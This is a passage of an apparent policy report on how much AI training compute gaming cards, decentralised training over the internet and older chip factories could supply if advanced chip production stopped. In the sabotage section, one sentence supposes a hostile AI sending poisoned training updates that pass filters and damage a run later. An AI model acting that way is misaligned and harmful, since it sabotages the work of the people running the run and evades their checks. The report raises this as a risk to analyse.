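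### Gathering cards into a data centre

The links would be much less of a problem if a buyer collected the cards in one building. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines whether China could do this to get around the controls. It concludes that gaming cards could replace data-centre chips after a substantial engineering effort. The buyer would have to adapt Nvidia's driver software and fit bulky cards into servers. Nvidia's licence also forbids using the drivers in data centres, so the buyer couldn't expect support or a warranty.

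IAPS interviewed specialists in distributed computing and simulated several stockpiling efforts up to 2035. It found that a well-funded buyer could gather hundreds of thousands or millions of cards over ten years. Such a stockpile could be used to repeat the training of GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computation as IAPS then expected GPT-5 to need. But it would fall short of the leading developers, and would probably have no more than a fifth of the computing power of China's domestically made AI chips.

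Gaming cards were attractive in that analysis partly because a high-end card cost less than a tenth as much as a data-centre chip and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance for the money. IAPS estimated that a data-centre chip would train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. After a production halt, the price advantage might disappear, because a large buyer would have to persuade people to sell cards they couldn't replace.

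Even so, one project would need only a small part of the stock. A million average cards, 0.6% of the middle estimate, would equal about 50,000 H100e. At 25% utilisation, they would take 18 or 19 days to do as much computation as GPT-4's training used, and about 15 months to do as much as Grok 4's.

### Getting round the memory limit

Owners can fit larger models onto a card by storing the weights at lower precision. QLoRA, a method that researchers at the University of Washington published in 2023, compresses each of a model's weights to 4 bits and trains only a small set of additional weights. Its developers used it to fine-tune a 33-billion-parameter model on a single 24-gigabyte card in less than 12 hours. According to IAPS, some Chinese workshops have instead put higher-capacity memory chips on gaming cards.

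A third approach keeps the model in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower than the card's but much cheaper per gigabyte. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to train models of up to 120 billion parameters on one H200, a data-centre accelerator, in a server with 1.5 terabytes of ordinary memory.

A language model processes text through dozens of layers in turn, so the chip needs only one layer at a time. MegaTrain copies a layer's weights to the chip, does the arithmetic, and discards them. It copies the next layer while the arithmetic is running, so the chip rarely has to wait. Training was 31% slower without this overlap. MegaTrain then goes through the layers in reverse to calculate the adjustments to the weights and sends these to ordinary memory, where the computer's main processor updates the weights.

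Yuan and colleagues also tested MegaTrain on an RTX 3090, a 2020 gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. MegaTrain could train a 14-billion-parameter model on the card, while an older offloading method ran out of memory.

| Model on an RTX 3090 | Ordinary memory needed (gigabytes) | Tokens a second | Time for 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 25 | 1,792 | 15 hours |
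| 7 billion parameters | 57 | 768 | 1.5 days |
| 14 billion parameters | 104 | 341 | 3.4 days |

With the largest of these models, the card did 3 × 10¹³ useful operations a second, about 43% of its peak in the mode used for training. So the constant copying wastes little of the card's speed. An H100 at 40% utilisation would still be 13 times as fast.

Offloading saves memory without reducing the arithmetic, so one card can fine-tune a mid-size model but can't realistically train one from scratch. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the RTX 3090 takes a few days to process 100 million tokens, a large fine-tuning dataset. It would take 93 years to process a trillion tokens, a modest amount for training a new model. Matching the computation used to train GPT-4 would take it 21,000 years.

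Most gaming computers also lack the ordinary memory that MegaTrain needs. In Steam's September survey, about half had at least 32 gigabytes, enough for the 3-billion-parameter model. Only 4% had the 64 gigabytes needed for the next size, and 0.5% had more. Memory modules are easy to add, though, and people could move them from other computers.

### How many owners have taken part before

The research project Folding@home uses volunteers' computers to simulate how proteins move. It divides the work into small packages, and each computer completes its package alone. When the project turned to the coronavirus in early 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million. Its researchers reported in *Nature Chemistry* in 2021 that about 280,000 graphics chips were running when computing power peaked. If 100 to 200 million gaming cards existed then, 0.1% to 0.3% of them took part.

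The volunteers were unpaid and paid for their own electricity. They had an unusually strong reason to help, many of them were at home, and installing the software took minutes. Many stopped after the first months of the pandemic, so a project that needed volunteers for years would probably keep fewer of them.

Ethereum mining shows how many gaming cards payment can attract. Until September 2022, people earned the cryptocurrency ether by using their cards to guess the answers to mathematical puzzles that secured its network. Just before this ended, the network was making about 900 trillion guesses a second. A typical card made around 50 million, so it would have taken 18 million cards to do all the work. Specialised mining machines did some of it, so the real number of cards was probably between 10 and 18 million, or 5 to 9% of a stock of 200 million.

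Miners earned about $18 billion in 2021, roughly $4 a day for a typical card. The boom also raised demand for new cards, and shipments reached 12.7 million in the third quarter of 2021, up 25.7% from a year earlier, according to TechPowerUp (2021). Many of the miners' cards were in investors' warehouses, so the share of ordinary gamers who mined was lower than 5 to 9%. After a production halt, investors could still buy used cards but couldn't order new ones.

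At the Folding@home rate of 0.2%, 320,000 of the 160 million cards would be available, equivalent to 16,000 H100e, or about as much as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. At the highest mining rate, about 14 million cards would be available, equivalent to 730,000 H100e. That is more than xAI had at the end of 2025, but it would add only 1.5% to the computing power of the accelerators in data centres.

A stronger incentive might bring in more. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, an hour on an average gaming card is worth 10 cents at the same price per unit of arithmetic. Electricity for a computer drawing 300 watts costs 5 cents an hour, at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, which leaves the owner about $1 a day. If a halt made rental prices five times as high, the owner could earn almost $11 a day, well above what mining paid in 2021. But customers would probably pay less for the same arithmetic on home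 computers than in a data centre, because the connections are slow and owners could copy the customer's model or data.

Mining and protein simulation also suited home computers better than AI training does. A card mining Ethereum needed only about 5 gigabytes of memory and exchanged very little data.

### Macs, consoles and phones

Apple's computers have modest arithmetic speed, but their graphics units can use a lot of memory because they share it with the main processor. Apple has sold a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes, enough to hold the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3 at 4 bits per parameter. For each token, the machine has to read only the active parameters, about 18.5 gigabytes. Its memory moves 819 gigabytes a second, which allows up to 44 tokens a second for one user. Reading long prompts is much slower because it depends on arithmetic speed.

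Nvidia now sells a similar design for Windows. NVIDIA (2026) said its RTX Spark computers would have up to 128 gigabytes of shared memory and could run 120-billion-parameter models. They went on sale only this autumn, so a halt at the end of 2026 would leave relatively few of them. Most other PCs have just a small graphics unit inside the main processor. Jon Peddie Research expects only 12% of PCs to have a separate graphics chip over the next few years (Peddie, 2026, *Q1’26 PC GPU shipments decreased by -7.5% from last quarter*).

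Sony has sold more than 90 million PlayStation 5 consoles. Each can do about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s at 16 bits, so together they come to almost 2 million H100e. But each has only 16 gigabytes of memory in total, and they run only software that Sony approves. A company could open its consoles to AI work, as Sony let PlayStation 3 owners join the distributed computing project Folding@home from 2007 to 2012.

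There are billions of smartphones, and recent ones can run models with a few billion parameters. But phones overheat under constant load, drain their batteries and have little memory to spare. They would keep small AI assistants available after a halt but would add almost nothing to training large models.

### Hardware in many millions of homes

Five companies own most of the world's accelerator capacity, but gaming cards are spread among millions of owners. Matching the computing power of one large data centre with 1 million H100e would take about 20 million average gaming cards, and nearly as many owners would have to agree. No public register lists these owners. A government could offer to buy cards or order people to hand them over, but it would then have to test, transport and install millions of boards of many different models.

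Gaming cards are also spread more evenly between countries than accelerators, most of which are in the United States. In Steam's September survey, 34% of users had the software set to English, 31% to Simplified Chinese (up from 24% in August) and 9% to Russian. If 24 to 31% of gaming cards are in China, those cards have a combined speed of about 2 to 2.5 million H100e, not far below the 3 million of the accelerators there. Language is only a rough guide to location, and Steam's users aren't representative of all card owners.

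This spread makes the cards very hard to confiscate or destroy. An inspector who seized 100,000 of them would remove less than 0.1% of the stock, and the owners of the rest could still run open-weight models without an internet connection. The cards are more vulnerable through their software, because most depend on drivers from one company. Nvidia made 94% of the cards shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Andreadis's *NVIDIA and GeForce RTX has 94% of the discrete GPU market*. A harmful driver update could disable many cards at once, though it wouldn't reach computers that were offline or whose owners had turned updates off.

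## Can scattered chips be combined to train one large model?

Scattered chips can be combined to train one model, but nobody has done this near the scale of a leading developer's training run. The largest run completed over the ordinary internet, Covenant-72B, used about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Combining a few large data centres would be much easier, because their owners could connect them with dedicated cables and lose very little efficiency.

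In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two ways to train a model on scattered chips. Distributed training combines several data centres in one run, perhaps because no single site has enough power. Decentralised training pools hardware from a community of owners, ideally without a central organiser, though according to the paper no project has yet managed without one.

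### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In the usual method, each group of chips calculates an update to its own copy of the model, and the groups must average their updates before the next step. An update contains one adjustment for every weight, so it is as large as the model.

time per exchange = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ line speed

For a model with 10 billion parameters at 2 bytes (16 bits) each, the update is 20 gigabytes. Sending it over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. If the chips take 10 seconds to compute each step and then wait for the update to be sent, they are idle more than 99% of the time. The table shows what happens if the groups exchange updates less often and compress them to 4 bits per parameter.

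| Exchange | Data sent (gigabytes) | Time per exchange | Training between exchanges | Share of time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 20 | 27 minutes | 10 seconds | 99% |
| Every 500 steps | 20 | 27 minutes | 83 minutes | 24% |
| Every 500 steps, at 4 bits | 5 | 7 minutes | 83 minutes | 7% |

These figures count one transfer per exchange. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) notes that a common way of averaging moves about twice as much data over each participant's line. That would raise the last two losses to 39% and 14%. Home uploads are also often slower than 100 megabits a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes 60 megabits a second and calculates that training DeepSeek V3 in the ordinary way over such lines would take 5,000 years.

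### Sending less data

Methods in which groups exchange updates rarely or in compressed form are known as low-communication training. The best known is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It repeats four steps:

1. Every group starts from the same copy of the model.
2. Each group trains its copy alone, typically for 500 steps, on its own part of the data.
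3. Each group subtracts its new weights from the starting weights, and the groups average these differences.
4. An "outer" update moves the shared model by that average, plus some momentum carried over from earlier rounds, and every group receives the result.

The chips within a group still need fast links because they exchange data at every step. The groups can be on different continents and use different types of chip, which would help after a halt, when few owners would have matching hardware.

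*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that divides the model itself among computers. Each computer holds only a few consecutive layers, runs the text through them and sends the intermediate results to a computer that holds the next few. Several computers hold each set of layers. Faster ones receive more work, and if one drops out, the others take over its share.

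The amount of data SWARM computers send each other depends on the size of these intermediate results, not on the number of weights. Doubling the width of a model's layers roughly quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the data to send, so communication takes up a smaller share of the training time for larger models. Ryabinin and colleagues used SWARM to train a model with a billion shared parameters on weak data-centre chips connected by links slower than 200 megabits a second.

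With DeMo, groups still exchange data at every step, but much less of it. Each group stores its momentum, a running total of recent updates, and applies a mathematical transform similar to the one in JPEG image compression. It sends only the largest components, subtracts them from the stored momentum and lets the rest build up until they are large enough to send. In *DeMo*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2024) trained a model of about 1 billion parameters this way. Each chip sent 55 megabytes per step instead of 2,417, with equal or better results on three tests. Over a 100-megabit-per-second line, that would cut the transfer from more than three minutes to 4.4 seconds. For a model ten times larger, the transfer would still take about 44 seconds at every step.

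Developers now combine these ideas. The method behind Covenant-72B trains locally for 30 steps, then sends only 64 of every 4,096 changes, at 2 bits each. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method that sends one part of the model at a time while training continues, so much of the transfer adds no time.

### How much worse the model gets

While groups of chips train separately, their copies of the model diverge, and averaging the copies loses some of the training progress. In Douillard and colleagues' tests on a 150-million-parameter model, exchanging updates every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 cut communication to a twentieth but raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.9%.

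The number of groups matters more. With 8 groups, the model reached a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same amount of computation and equally large batches. Training with one group for eight times as long did better still, at 14.72. Using 64 groups took eight times as much computation as using 8, but only lowered perplexity to 14.96. These experiments used small models and short runs, and a commenter on the forum post *INTELLECT-1 Release* argues that they stopped too early to show how efficiently eight groups use their chips.

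Better evidence comes from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. From their results, Epoch AI calculates that going from one group to eight has the same effect as dividing the training computation by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase costs the same again, *n* groups need this much more computation to match a single cluster:

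extra computation ≈ 1.5^(log₈ *n*)

That gives 2.25 times as much for 64 groups and 6 times for 10,000. Nobody has tested the rule with anything like 10,000 groups.

Larger models seem to lose less from split training. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo improves relative to ordinary training as models grow. In the earlier tests, using eight groups instead of one improved a 60-million-parameter model by 4.3% and a 400-million-parameter model by 7.5%. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), a paper on finding hidden data centres, found in simulations that splitting a run barely changes the total computation unless there are many groups with little memory and slow links. It also notes that the true overhead at frontier scale is unknown.

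With a moderate penalty, scattered chips could still train a large model after a production halt. Suppose 64 owners each had 64 B200s, or about 10,000 H100e in total. In one building, those chips could match GPT-4's training computation in about 57 days. Spread among their owners, with a 2.25-fold penalty, they would need just over four months, plus the time spent exchanging updates.

### Training runs over the internet

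Prime Intellect, a start-up, finished the first 10-billion-parameter run of this kind, INTELLECT-1, in late 2024. Up to 14 groups of eight H100s trained the model on a trillion tokens. They trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for 8.3 minutes, so the chips were busy 82% of the time. Epoch AI rates the model about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a conventionally trained model from around the same time that used a similar amount of computation. INTELLECT-1's quality was low mainly because the run was small.

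Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation. The run started on 12 September 2025, according to Templar's *Checkpoint One*, and the team announced the finished model on 10 March 2026, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 70 participants trained the model on 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight B200s could join and earn cryptocurrency for useful work. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, which had 20 minutes of training and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

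Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6% in the same comparison, though it did better on some other tests. The two models had different training data, so this is only a rough check on the method, but it suggests that training over the internet did not make the model much worse. However, Llama 2 came out in 2023, and Covenant-72B is far behind the best open-weight models of 2026.

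Avraham and colleagues' Agora is closer to the idea of pooling home computers. In 2026 their company, Pluralis, used it to train an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens over 40 days. Most of the 330 computers had consumer graphics cards and internet connections. Agora splits the model into stages, as SWARM does, and compresses the data sent between them about a hundredfold. For the same rated speed, it processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. Judging by its reported throughput, the whole pool did only about as much work as 26 H100s in such a cluster.

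| Run | Parameters (billions) | Tokens (billions) | Hardware | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 | 1,000 | Up to 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B | 72 | 1,100 | Up to 20 groups of eight or more B200s | 5 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 | 500 | 330 computers, mostly with consumer cards | 3 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B | 100 | 1.1 | 48 A100s | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Some projects have worked with larger models without fully training them. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a two-day test by the company Macrocosmos on single A100s in five American data centres. The chips trained about 65% as fast as they would have in one place, but the company stopped after 1.1 billion tokens to save money. 0G's *DiLoCoX 107B decentralized AI training* lists a 107-billion-parameter model for its method, but calls the work a general framework rather than a single training run.

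Covenant-72B therefore still appears to be the completed decentralised run that used the most computation. GPT-4 used about 40 times as much, and the largest runs of late 2026 probably use 10,000 times as much. Epoch AI found that the computation used in decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading developers. Another year of twentyfold growth would have produced a decentralised run of around 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2026, but no project seems to have come close.

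A modest cluster in one building can do more than any of these networks. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the organisation Open Athena started training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on about 18 trillion tokens. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the hardware at 11 racks of 72 GB200s each and the total training compute at 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost six times that of Covenant-72B. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough GB200s to fill about 26,000 such racks. If advanced chip production stopped, a developer would probably find it easier to rent a dozen of these racks than to coordinate chips owned by hundreds of strangers.

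### Linking a few data centres

Large companies can still use the ordinary training method, in which sites exchange updates at every step, if they build fast enough links between them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out a plan for 23 data centres in the eastern United States, totalling 10 gigawatts. They would hold about 3.7 million GB200s and could complete a training run 100 times the size of Grok 4's in roughly 100 days.

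The plan assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters and a training step every 4.8 seconds. To keep the delay below 5% of each step, the sites would have to exchange updates in a quarter of a second. Bandwidth is a bigger difficulty than distance. Signals would take only 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre, but each link would have to carry 6 petabits a second, 60 million times as much as a 100-megabit line.

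Companies of this size could afford even that. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre and its installation would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million, together less than 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centres. But the plan requires about 5,500 of the fastest switches, which contain leading-edge chips. After a halt, builders would have to take them from existing networks.

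The chips are already installed, so their owners would only have to link the sites. If the five largest sites were linked, their 4.4 million H100e could complete a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's in about five weeks. The largest site alone would need four and a half months.

Training methods that need little communication between sites may make new cables unnecessary. Google DeepMind (2026) used one such method, Decoupled DiLoCo, to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which data centres can get from existing internet connections. The model matched conventionally trained models on benchmarks, although it is small by current standards. In simulations, Decoupled DiLoCo also kept doing useful work as hardware failures increased, while other approaches slowed sharply. That would be valuable for an ageing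 stock of chips.

### Why reinforcement learning and search are easier to scatter

In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts at a task don't depend on each other, so each computer can work alone and send back only text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 40 kilobytes, which a 100-megabit line can carry in a few thousandths of a second.

The computers do need new copies of the weights from time to time. Downloading a 32-billion-parameter model at 8 bits takes 43 minutes on the same line. The computers can keep working during the download because, as Epoch AI explains, training still succeeds when the attempts come from a version of the model that is two to five updates old.

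Prime Intellect tested this in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, which started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The training used more than 800 nodes. Generating attempts took four times as much computation as updating the weights, so about 80% of the computation was easy to spread out. The resulting model was only slightly better than QwQ-32B in mathematics and programming. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor model, INTELLECT-3, on a central cluster.

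Search needs even less communication. Thousands of computers can run the same trained model on a hard problem, each trying different proofs or programs, while a checker keeps the ones that work. The model's weights never change, so the computers need to send almost nothing after the first download.

However, each computer must be able to hold the model. BigScience's *Petals* lets people run a model split across several home computers, but with a 70-billion-parameter model it produces at most 6 tokens a second for one user. A single RTX 5090 is about as fast when the part of the model that doesn't fit on the card is kept in the computer's ordinary memory.

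Independent work can also replace averaging in the earlier stages of training. In a 70-day competition in 2026, participants each tried to improve the current best version of an 8.6-billion-parameter model on their own hardware. A new version replaced the old one only if it was clearly better at predicting text. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* reports that 203 of 2,163 challengers succeeded, and that the final model scored 75% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. Nobody has reproduced the scores, and the developers haven't documented whether the training data included test questions. The method is also wasteful, since about nine out of ten challengers contributed nothing to the final model.

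Fine-tuning an open-weight model is another realistic use of scattered chips. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) compressed both the updates and the data passing between parts of a model. Over slow links, this compression made training more than 40 times as fast, with results at least as good.

### Memory, dropouts and sabotage

With DiLoCo, every participant has to hold the whole model. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1,150 gigabytes of memory during training, which is why Covenant-72B required servers with eight B200s. Cruz puts the rent for one such server at about $50 an hour. In *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) reduce the memory requirement for mixture-of-experts models by having each participant train only some of the experts.

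Splitting a model into stages lets smaller machines help train it, but most gaming cards have too little memory for the splits tried so far. Agora split 8.6 billion parameters into seven stages that each needed about 20 gigabytes of memory, while the most common gaming card has 12 gigabytes. On such cards, a 100-billion-parameter model would need more than 130 stages, and every batch of text would pass through all of them and back over home connections.

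If that worked, the number of cards would be less of a problem. Owners would supply about 320,000 average cards if the same share took part as joined Folding@home in 2020. Those cards could match GPT-4's training computation in 66 days at Agora's efficiency. But they would hold around 2,400 copies of the model, and averaging that many would make training less efficient. If the penalty followed Epoch AI's rule, training an equally good model would take about ten months. This estimate extrapolates a thousandfold from a 330-computer run, so the real time could be much longer.

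Home computers also join and leave during training. Over Agora's 40 days, computers joined 669 times and left 607 times, with a departure about every 95 minutes. In ordinary training, each departure would have stopped the run. Agora sent the work to other computers handling the same stage, and its results stayed close to those of a conventional run. In smaller tests, training still worked when some computers were ten times as fast as others. It got worse when fewer than about 85% of computers took part in the averaging, but recovered once the system removed the failing machines. Pluralis had earlier trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model with more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips.

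Open participation also lets in people who send useless or harmful updates. When Macrocosmos opened a 15-billion-parameter run to the public in June 2025, overload and deliberate attacks brought it down almost immediately. Covenant-72B's organisers tested updates from a sample of participants by measuring whether they improved the model's predictions. Participants lost points if their update helped more on random text than on their assigned text, which suggested copying. The system also limited the size of each update so that no single one could dominate. On average, 24.4 participants sent updates in each round and the system used 16.9. Some updates went unused only because the system accepted at most 20 per round.

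These defences have worked against people trying to earn money without doing the work. A government or hostile AI that wanted to ruin a run could send updates that pass the tests and do damage later. The published runs provide little evidence of how well the filters would stop that.

Somebody also has to coordinate the scattered chips. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) points out that even universities willing to share their chips have firewalls and incompatible software that no single operator controls. Covenant-72B's training schedule had to be extended because fewer participants took part than planned. According to BlockEden.xyz, its team later left the network, and their successors announced a trillion-parameter run. The model the successors had released by August was the 8.6-billion-parameter one from the competition.

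The networks also rely on central services, even though their hardware is scattered. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged updates through Cloudflare's storage service, and Pluralis ran the servers that admitted computers to Agora and saved copies of the model. Anyone trying to stop such a run could target those services instead of the home computers.

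## What AI chips could older factories still make?

Factories with 12- to 16-nanometre processes could still make AI chips that are about an eighth as fast as an H100. If they gave a tenth of their capacity to these chips, they might add 1.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) a year. The plausible range is wide, from 0.4 to 11 million, mainly because it is hard to predict how much capacity would be moved from other products. By comparison, leading-edge factories were on course to add about 10 million H100e in the last quarter of 2026 alone.

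### What older processes have already produced

Several well-known AI chips were made on processes that would keep running if advanced chip production stopped. The table compares the makers' specifications for these chips with those for the H100, which TSMC makes on a 5-nanometre-class process.

| Chip | Process (nm) | 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | Power (watts) | Chips to match an H100 | Watts to match an H100 |
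|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's first TPU (2015) | 28 | 92 (8-bit only) | 8 | 34 | 75 | 22 | 1,600 |
| Nvidia P100 (2016) | 16 | 21 | 16 | 732 | 300 | 47 | 14,000 |
| Nvidia V100 (2017) | 12 | 125 | 16 or 32 | 900 | 300 | 8 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia Titan RTX (2018) | 12 | 130 | 24 | 672 | 280 | 8 | 2,100 |
| Groq's first chip (2019) | 14 | 188 | 0.23 | 80,000 | 275 | 5 | 1,400 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 5-nm class | 989 | 80 | 3,350 | 700 | 1 | 700 |

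Eight V100s match one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic but draw 1,700 watts more. Over a year of constant use, the extra electricity would cost about $1,200 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI's method would count 16 V100s as one H100e, because the V100, unlike the H100, can't speed up by switching to 8-bit numbers. The estimates below compare 16-bit speeds, a better comparison for training.

Nvidia's V100 is six times as fast as its P100 at the same power, although the V100 is made on TSMC's 12-nanometre process, which is only a refinement of the 16-nanometre process used for the P100. Nvidia made the chip a third larger and added units that only multiply blocks of numbers, the main operation in AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes this kind of specialisation as a way to keep improving performance, at least for a time.

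Google's first TPU looks efficient in the table because it handled only 8-bit whole numbers. It could run models but not train them, and its memory was so slow that a model filling all 8 gigabytes would generate about four tokens a second.

### Why the same work costs more

Moving a circuit from 12 to 5 nanometres cuts its area by 78%, its power by 57% and its delay by about half, according to the scaling figures in *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*.

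To price these differences, CSET's 2020 report started with a hypothetical 5-nanometre chip as large as the P100, with an area of 610 square millimetres and 90.7 billion transistors, as 3DTested's *TSMC’s Estimated Wafer Prices Revealed* describes. It then estimated the cost of making the same number of transistors on older processes, where they would have to be spread over several chips.

A wafer is the disc of silicon on which a factory prints many chips at once. CSET estimated that TSMC charged $3,984 for a wafer made with its older 16/12-nanometre process and $16,988 for one made with its newer 5-nanometre process. But the older wafer held only enough transistors for 12 of the imaginary chips, compared with 71 on the newer one, so the silicon for each chip cost $331 on the older process and $238 on the newer one.

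The next table adds the report's estimates for design, packaging and electricity. The last column combines production with three years of use.

| Process (nm) | Silicon | Full production cost | Electricity per year | Three-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | $453 | $740 | $2,320 | $7,700 |
| 16/12 | $331 | $577 | $622 | $2,440 |
| 7 | $233 | $421 | $242 | $1,150 |
| 5 | $238 | $426 | $194 | $1,010 |

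The cost of electricity exceeds the cost of production within four months at 28 nanometres and eleven months at 16/12, but takes more than two years to do so at 5 nanometres. Over three years, the two costs combined are 7.6 times as high at 28 nanometres as at 5, but only 2.4 times as high at 16/12. CSET's general warning that older chips cost at least ten times as much therefore overstates the extra cost of the best older processes. The 33-fold gap that Buteau cites from the same model in *Compute Is Not a Commodity* is for the 90-nanometre process.

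The model leaves out memory, servers and networks, and assumes that a chip's usefulness depends on its number of transistors. Even so, its results suggest that money wouldn't be the main obstacle after a halt. Buyers were paying $25,000 or more for an H100 even though better chips were coming, so they could afford to pay several times what it costs to make an old design if nothing else were for sale.

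### How far better design can close the gap

Chip designers could apply much of what they have learned since the V100 to a 12-nanometre chip. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving a large chip from 12 to 3 nanometres makes language models run at most 2.9 times as fast, even though the chip's total arithmetic speed rises 14.5-fold. Language models gain less because the chip spends part of its time waiting for memory, which smaller transistors don't speed up.

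For language models, the article assumes that arithmetic takes 64% of the time on the older chip, memory transfers 26% and other delays 10%. With the other delays shrinking about 2.6-fold, the overall gain is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 2.9

The article also simulates a specialised 12-nanometre chip called Galileo. The largest version has an area of 830 square millimetres, about the largest chip a factory can print. It reaches 590 trillion 16-bit operations a second, nearly five times as many as the V100, which is made on the same class of process. Across a set of standard tests, it ran models 1.4 times as fast as a 350-watt version of the H100 and trained them 1.1 times as fast.

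Those results are probably too optimistic for today's large models. Galileo exists only in simulation, and it still uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The language model in the tests was BERT, a 2018 model small enough to fit on a single chip. The H100 trained it faster because it could use 8-bit numbers.

Large models run on many chips at once, which makes weak chips less useful than their speed implies. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, says in the interview *Dylan Patel* that data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one between nearby chips, and about a tenth of one between racks. If eight small chips replace one large chip, more of the data has to travel over the slower connections. Patel thinks this partly explains why Blackwells run large models about 20 times as fast as Hoppers, although both are made with a similar process.

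On 16-bit specifications, a V100 needs 4.5 times as much electricity as a B200 for the same arithmetic, but in the second-hand cluster built by Cao and colleagues, V100s used about 40 times as much per token. Some of that difference comes from the B200's ability to use numbers with fewer bits. A new 12-nanometre design could do that too, but it couldn't fit as much arithmetic into one package as a B200 does.

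### China's DF1000

The strongest commercial claim for an older process comes from Dongfang Suanxin, a Shanghai start-up with state funding, which launched a 14-nanometre AI chip called the DF1000 on 13 July 2026. The company says the chip performs 520 trillion 16-bit operations a second, has memory bandwidth of 6.4 terabytes a second, and links to other chips at 900 gigabytes a second (Chen, 2026, *Nvidia’s future challenger?*). The company expected to start shipping it by the end of the year.

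If those figures are right, the DF1000 has just over half the H100's arithmetic speed and almost twice its memory bandwidth. Its bandwidth would also exceed that of Nvidia's H200, as TrendForce's *China’s Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026) notes. Matching the arithmetic speed of one H100 would take two DF1000s, compared with eight V100s.

The bandwidth comes from stacking ordinary memory directly on top of the processor, so data travels a tiny distance vertically instead of sideways to a separate stack. The factory joins a wafer of memory to a wafer of logic through metal contacts, which are spaced less than a thousandth of a millimetre apart according to 快科技's *全球首款！国产3D AI芯片发布* (2026). The company also says its chip can rearrange its circuits to suit different calculations, which should keep more of the circuits in use.

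The company presents the DF1000 as a chip for both training and inference, and sells a 64-chip system rated at 33 quadrillion operations a second. That rating is 64 times the speed of one chip, so it doesn't show how well the chips work together. Live in the Future's *A Chinese Startup Built an AI Chip on 14nm* noted in July that nobody had independently tested the DF1000.

There are reasons to be cautious until someone does. Wei Shaojun, the company's founder, had earlier described a similar design with 14-nanometre logic and 18-nanometre memory. Tom's Hardware's *China claims domestically-designed 14nm logic chips can rival 4nm Nvidia silicon* gives the design's claimed speed as 120 trillion operations a second, less than a quarter of the DF1000's. Wei also claimed that it performs two trillion operations a second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100, which is made on a much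 newer process.

The launch reports by 快科技 don't give the DF1000's power draw or memory capacity. Heat is a particular concern because the memory sits on top of the hot processor and loses its contents faster as it warms up. At the V100's computing speed per square millimetre, a chip as fast as the DF1000 would need about 3,400 square millimetres of silicon, which is more than four of the largest chips a factory can print, while at the density simulated for Galileo it would need only one chip of that size.

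The DF1000 could matter more after a halt than its sales so far suggest. Chinese suppliers handle everything from making the wafers to packaging and servers, according to 快科技's *全球首颗大算力3D芯片！东方算芯DF1000发布* (2026). The DF1000's maker planned to launch a successor in late 2026 and another a year later.

### Memory and packaging

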